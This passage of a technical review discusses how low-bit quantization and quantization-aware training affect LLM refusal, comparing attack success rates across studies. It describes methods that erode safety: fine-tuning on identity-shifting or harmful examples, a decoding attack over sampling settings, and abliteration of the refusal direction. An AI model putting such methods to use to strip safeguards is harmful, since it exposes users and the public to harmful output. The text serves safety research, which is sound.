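Activations can also affect how an error grows through the network. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 50 pairs of weight-only quantization methods at 3 and 4 bits, on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The methods tended to do badly on the same texts, with an average correlation of 0.82. The magnitude of the original model's hidden states helped predict which texts, and Chang and colleagues link it to how errors accumulate and amplify across layers. A training method that changes the hidden states could therefore affect weight-only quantization too, though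 not necessarily for the better.

Their result concerns how well a model predicts text. Refusal seems to depend more on the quantization method, since plain rounding, AWQ and Q4_K_M changed Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by −10.3, +1.0 and +2.5 points. For the weight-only files that most people download, the more direct remedies are to reduce the weights' rounding error, as KURE does, or to train the model with that error present.

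## Measured refusal in models trained for low precision

No one appears to have published a direct test, which would apply the same safety training and quantization to a model trained to avoid outliers and to an otherwise identical conventional model. The closest evidence comes from chat models that researchers quantized with and without further training, and from models that developers released in low-bit form.

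A related idea is to choose the optimizer for the safety training itself. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) proposes zeroth-order optimization, which estimates gradients only from values of the loss. A common version moves the weights w a small distance ε in a random direction u, then in the opposite direction, and compares the losses:

g = u · [L(w + εu) − L(w − εu)] / (2ε)

On average, this is the gradient of a loss smoothed over nearby weights, so it should favor solutions that tolerate small random changes to the weights. Sharpness-aware minimization has a similar aim, but this method smooths the safety loss. Because it targets safety directly, its success would not show that ordinary quantization-friendly training protects refusal.

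### Attack success with four quantization methods

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, quantized Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful AdvBench requests that a model fulfills. Before quantization, it was 0.3% for Llama and 9.2% for Gemma. They compared four methods:

- **AWQ** rounds the finished model without training it.
- **AQLM** represents groups of weights as sums of entries from lookup tables, then fine-tunes the result.
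- **LLM-QAT** is ordinary quantization-aware training that updates all the weights.
- **QLoRA** freezes the rounded weights and trains small adapters at higher precision.

Chen and colleagues classify AQLM as PTQ and QLoRA as QAT, but both are borderline cases. AQLM includes some training, and people mostly use QLoRA to teach a model a new task using less memory, although its adapters can also learn to compensate for rounding.

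The three methods that involve training each used three datasets. The first was benign and came from UltraChat, a collection of helpful conversations. The second had ten "identity-shifting" examples, which contain nothing harmful but teach the model to be absolutely obedient. The third had ten harmful requests with harmful answers. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Method | Benign, 8-bit | Benign, 4-bit | Identity, 8-bit | Identity, 4-bit | Harmful, 8-bit | Harmful, 4-bit |
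|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | AQLM | 17.1 | 18.5 | 73.3 | 75.5 | 75.3 | 77.4 |
| Llama | LLM-QAT | 15.1 | 16.9 | 76.1 | 82.9 | 65.4 | 71.2 |
| Llama | QLoRA | 41.7 | 42.3 | 76.7 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| Gemma | AQLM | 23.7 | 25.3 | 60.4 | 69.9 | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Gemma | LLM-QAT | 18.4 | 20.7 | 63.5 | 68.4 | 50.1 | 52.9 |
| Gemma | QLoRA | 37.1 | 39.4 | 64.0 | 68.6 | 58.9 | 61.3 |

The training data mattered much more than the number of bits. Going from 8 to 4 bits raised the rate by at most 9.5 points, while going from benign to harmful data at 4 bits raised it by 22 to 59 points. The identity-shifting results are less comparable with the others because those tests also included an instruction to obey in the system prompt.

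AWQ needs no such data, so it has a single result for each model and bit width. For Llama at 4 bits, the main comparison gives an attack success rate of 42.4% for AWQ, against 16.9% for LLM-QAT with benign data. These figures are not directly comparable because Chen and colleagues tested AWQ under a decoding attack, which tries many sampling settings to find one that gets a harmful reply. The 16-bit Llama was already vulnerable to this attack, with success rates of 18.2% to 29.8% depending on the setting. At the setting where AWQ reached 42.4%, the 16-bit model was already at 25.1%, so AWQ added about 17 points.

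A separate comparison on Llama puts AWQ much closer to LLM-QAT. The other methods used benign data, and the rates are again in percent.

| Bits | AWQ | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.5 | 17.1 | 15.1 | 41.7 |
| 4 | 17.4 | 18.5 | 16.9 | 42.3 |
| 3 | 29.5 | 28.6 | 25.4 | 67.3 |
| 2 | 38.6 | 40.1 | 36.9 | 82.0 |

At 4 bits, LLM-QAT's advantage over AWQ is half a percentage point, or about three of AdvBench's 520 requests. At 8 bits, AWQ did better. Separating the effects of rounding and sampling requires a factorial design, which tests every precision at every sampling setting. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) uses a design of this kind.

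### Adapting to rounding or training on new data

LLM-QAT does two things at once: it adapts the model to rounding, and it trains the model on new text. A 16-bit model trained on the same text would separate them:

total change = (16-bit model after training − original) + (QAT model − 16-bit model after training)

The first part is the effect of the new data, and the second is the effect of rounding and anything else that differs between QAT and ordinary fine-tuning.

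Chen and colleagues did not report this 16-bit comparison for UltraChat, the case that matters most for ordinary QAT, but they did for the other two kinds of data, including a larger set of 100 harmful examples. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Training data | Model | Original | 16-bit after training | LLM-QAT, 8-bit | LLM-QAT, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 identity-shifting examples | Llama | 0.3 | 68.2 | 76.1 | 82.9 |
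| 10 identity-shifting examples | Gemma | 9.2 | 59.1 | 63.5 | 68.4 |
| 10 harmful examples | Llama | 0.3 | 50.0 | 65.4 | 71.2 |
| 10 harmful examples | Gemma | 9.2 | 42.3 | 50.1 | 52.9 |
| 100 harmful examples | Llama | 0.3 | 80.3 | 87.2 | 93.8 |
| 100 harmful examples | Gemma | 9.2 | 70.0 | 74.3 | 75.9 |

Training at 16 bits produced 70% to 91% of the increase seen with 4-bit LLM-QAT. Rounding probably doesn't explain all of the rest. After training on ten harmful examples, the 8-bit Llama was 15 points worse than the 16-bit one, even though an 8-bit quantization step is about 18 times smaller than a 4-bit step. Differences in training, such as the learning rate, may explain part of this gap.

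The benign results show a similar pattern. Llama's rate with LLM-QAT was 15.1% at 8 bits and 16.9% at 4 bits. If rounding were the main cause, the 8-bit model should have stayed close to the original's 0.3%.

AWQ's 8-bit rate was 10.5%, even though AWQ involves no training and 8-bit rounding caused no significant change in Kaya's experiments. Perhaps the original model's 0.3% came from an easier test than the later figures. Chen and colleagues mix test conditions elsewhere, comparing the original's 0.3% with AWQ's 42.4%, which came from the decoding attack. The increases over the original may therefore be exaggerated, and comparisons among the trained versions are more reliable.

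Training on benign data can plausibly weaken refusal because every example teaches the model to open with a helpful reply and none teaches it to open with an apology. The paper describes the benign dataset both as ten sampled conversations and as a full pass through UltraChat, so it is unclear how much of this training the models received.

Training with a safety signal had the opposite effect. For each prompt, Chen and colleagues treated the original model's reply as the preferred answer and the quantized model's reply as the rejected one. They then minimized the loss used in direct preference optimization (DPO):

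−log σ(β · [log(π(y_w) / π₀(y_w)) − log(π(y_l) / π₀(y_l))])

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training assigns to reply y, and π₀(y) is the probability that the quantized model assigned to it before the repair. The preferred reply is y_w, the rejected reply is y_l, σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the model shifts probability from the quantized model's reply toward the original model's reply.

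The Q-resafe method updates only the weights that matter most for safety, ranking them by |w · ∂L/∂w|, the absolute value of a weight times the gradient of the loss. The table compares it with ordinary DPO and supervised fine-tuning on 4-bit versions of Llama.

| Starting point | No repair | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Q-resafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 12.4% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 26.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

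Ordinary DPO worked as well as Q-resafe, which mainly saved computing time (1.2 GPU-hours instead of 9.6 for the LLM-QAT model). The repaired models were still 4-bit, so the format can represent nearly all of the original model's resistance to these requests. In NVIDIA's gpt-oss experiment, QAT likewise preserved a change in refusal taught by its training data. Chen and colleagues tested general ability but not over-refusal, so part of the improvement could come from the models refusing more requests of every kind.

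### The 66-variant audit

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, audited 66 quantized variants made with four post-training methods and two methods that involve training, QLoRA and QAT with the straight-through estimator. Both kinds of method could weaken safety, and the two that involve training tended to be less safe than the post-training methods. No method was consistently the safest across models, tests and bit widths.

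Their results for post-training methods show how much the ranking depends on the model. The next table gives the share of safe replies to 1,067 questions that the researchers chose because a well-behaved model would probably decline them. A language model judged the replies and agreed with human experts 92% of the time.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 93.06% | 84.82% |
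| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.50% | 83.13% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.25% | 76.38% |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.44% | 79.48% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.03% | 77.88% |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 84.25% | 70.10% |

Among the 4-bit versions, QUIK was the safest for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. QUIK keeps the most important channels at higher precision, and QuIP# smooths the weights with a Hadamard transform before rounding them. Both methods are designed to limit the damage from unusually large or important values, but neither protected safety reliably. For Llama, even 2-bit AQLM was safer than 4-bit QuIP#.

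The audit also gives a reason to distrust SafetyBench, the multiple-choice test, as a measure of refusal. Kharinaev and colleagues included an "abliterated" Llama, a version with its refusal direction removed. Human experts judged 37.03% of its replies unsafe, compared with 7.36% for the original, yet both models scored 73.90 on SafetyBench. Since the score can stay the same after an almost complete loss of refusal, the SafetyBench gains that Wee and colleagues measured are weak evidence that their method preserves refusal.

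### Conflicting claims about QAT

Chen and colleagues conclude that QAT generally preserves more safety than PTQ when the training data are benign. By contrast, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, write that earlier work consistently finds that QAT tends to degrade safety, while the results for PTQ are inconclusive. They connect this with evidence that even benign fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Their experiments cover only post-training methods, so their claim about QAT is based on earlier studies, mainly those of Kharinaev and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues.

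Part of the conflict comes from comparing QAT with different baselines, since QAT can make a model less safe than its 16-bit original and still leave it safer than PTQ would. But the data in *Q-resafe* offer little support for the claim that QAT preserves safety better than PTQ.

For Llama at 4 bits with benign data, the two methods that Chen and colleagues class as QAT averaged 29.6%. The two they class as PTQ averaged 30.5% using AWQ's figure from the decoding attack, but only 18.0% using its figure from the comparison across bit widths. For Gemma, AWQ had the lowest rate of the four methods (17.9%), even under the decoding attack.

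Comparing LLM-QAT with AQLM is fairer, since both involve fine-tuning. With benign data at 4 bits, LLM-QAT's rate was 1.6 points lower than AQLM's for Llama and 4.6 points lower for Gemma, both small differences from single comparisons. With identity-shifting data, LLM-QAT did worse than AQLM on Llama and slightly better on Gemma.

PTQ is not a safe default either, since seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds that Kadadekar tested lost 12 to 68 points of refusal. The choice between QAT and PTQ seems to matter less than the particular method, the model and the training data. The clearest risk is applying QAT to a safety-trained model using data without refusals, because simulated rounding does not stop that data from weakening refusal.

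This risk depends on the order of training. If a model has low-bit weights from the start, its developer can put safety training last, so that no later general training erodes it. The fine-tuning experiments therefore can't predict how well such a model will refuse.

### Ternary models

The Spectra suite, whose ternary and 16-bit models share their training data, offers the closest match between low-bit and ordinary models. Kaushal and colleagues tested them for stereotyping on the BBQ Lite and CrowS-Pairs benchmarks. Below a billion parameters, the ternary models showed less stereotyping than 16-bit models with the same number of parameters, but the difference disappeared at 2.4 and 3.9 billion.

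Stereotyping rose with ability in these models, so the smaller ternary models may have looked less biased only because they had learned less. The comparison also depends on how model size is measured. The 3.9-billion-parameter ternary model takes up less memory than the 16-bit model with 830 million parameters but showed considerably more stereotyping. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, no model in the suite did much better than guessing.

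These results suggest that ternary weights have little effect on bias at a given level of ability. They can't show how ternary weights affect refusal, because the Spectra models had no safety training.

BitNet b1.58 2B4T received some safety training as part of its preference training, in which Ma and colleagues used DPO on two general collections of preferred and rejected replies. Their evaluation covers knowledge, reasoning, math, code and conversation but includes no harmful requests. The only related test is TruthfulQA, where BitNet scored 45.31 and Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 46.67.

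A refusal test of BitNet would be especially useful because its preference training used a learning rate of 0.0000002, about a sixteenth of the rate at which Sahai and colleagues saw the effects of fine-tuning disappear when they exported ternary models. However, their models started from latent weights already rounded to bf16, and BitNet's may not have. Only testing the released ternary weights would show whether preference training made the model refuse harmful requests.

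### Why a safe 4-bit model is weak evidence

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 models with 3 to 235 billion parameters, using five safety datasets and 56 jailbreak techniques. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, whose later training included MXFP4 rounding, were among the three safest.

The third was Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, which Alibaba released with 16-bit weights, so a model evidently doesn't need 4-bit training to rank that high. All three reason before they answer, and the study attributes their safety to reasoning and self-reflection. OpenAI's safety training and choice of data are other possible causes. Comparing more models wouldn't remove these differences, because each developer changes many things at once.

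Differences between models can easily hide the effect of rounding. When Kaya gave three ordinary chat models harmful requests without supplying the start of a reply, they complied at these rates:

| Model | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.6% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.4% | 4.4% |

The 4-bit Qwen3-4B is the safest of the three 4-bit models by this measure, but its 16-bit original was just as safe. Llama-3.2-3B complied slightly less after ordinary rounding, although the change was not significant after correction for multiple tests. None of these models needed low-bit training to have a low compliance rate at 4 bits.

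Google's results for Gemma also don't show whether QAT protects refusal. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety, with few unjustified refusals. Google ran these tests without safety filters, so they measure the models themselves. But they compare generations of Gemma, which differ in far more than their tolerance for rounding. Measuring the effect of QAT would require comparing a QAT version with the 16-bit model it came from and with an ordinary 4-bit copy of that model.

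Kimi K2 Thinking poses a similar problem. It underwent QAT during the later stages of training, so a safety score for the released 4-bit model would reflect both QAT and everything else the model learned in those stages.

The Spectra models could provide a cleaner test. Researchers could give the ternary and 16-bit models with 3.9 billion parameters the same safety training, then make a 4-bit GPTQ copy of the 16-bit one. Measuring refusal and over-refusal in all three would show how a model trained with ternary weights differs from one rounded after training. Comparing the ternary model with the original 16-bit model would show how much of that difference existed before rounding.
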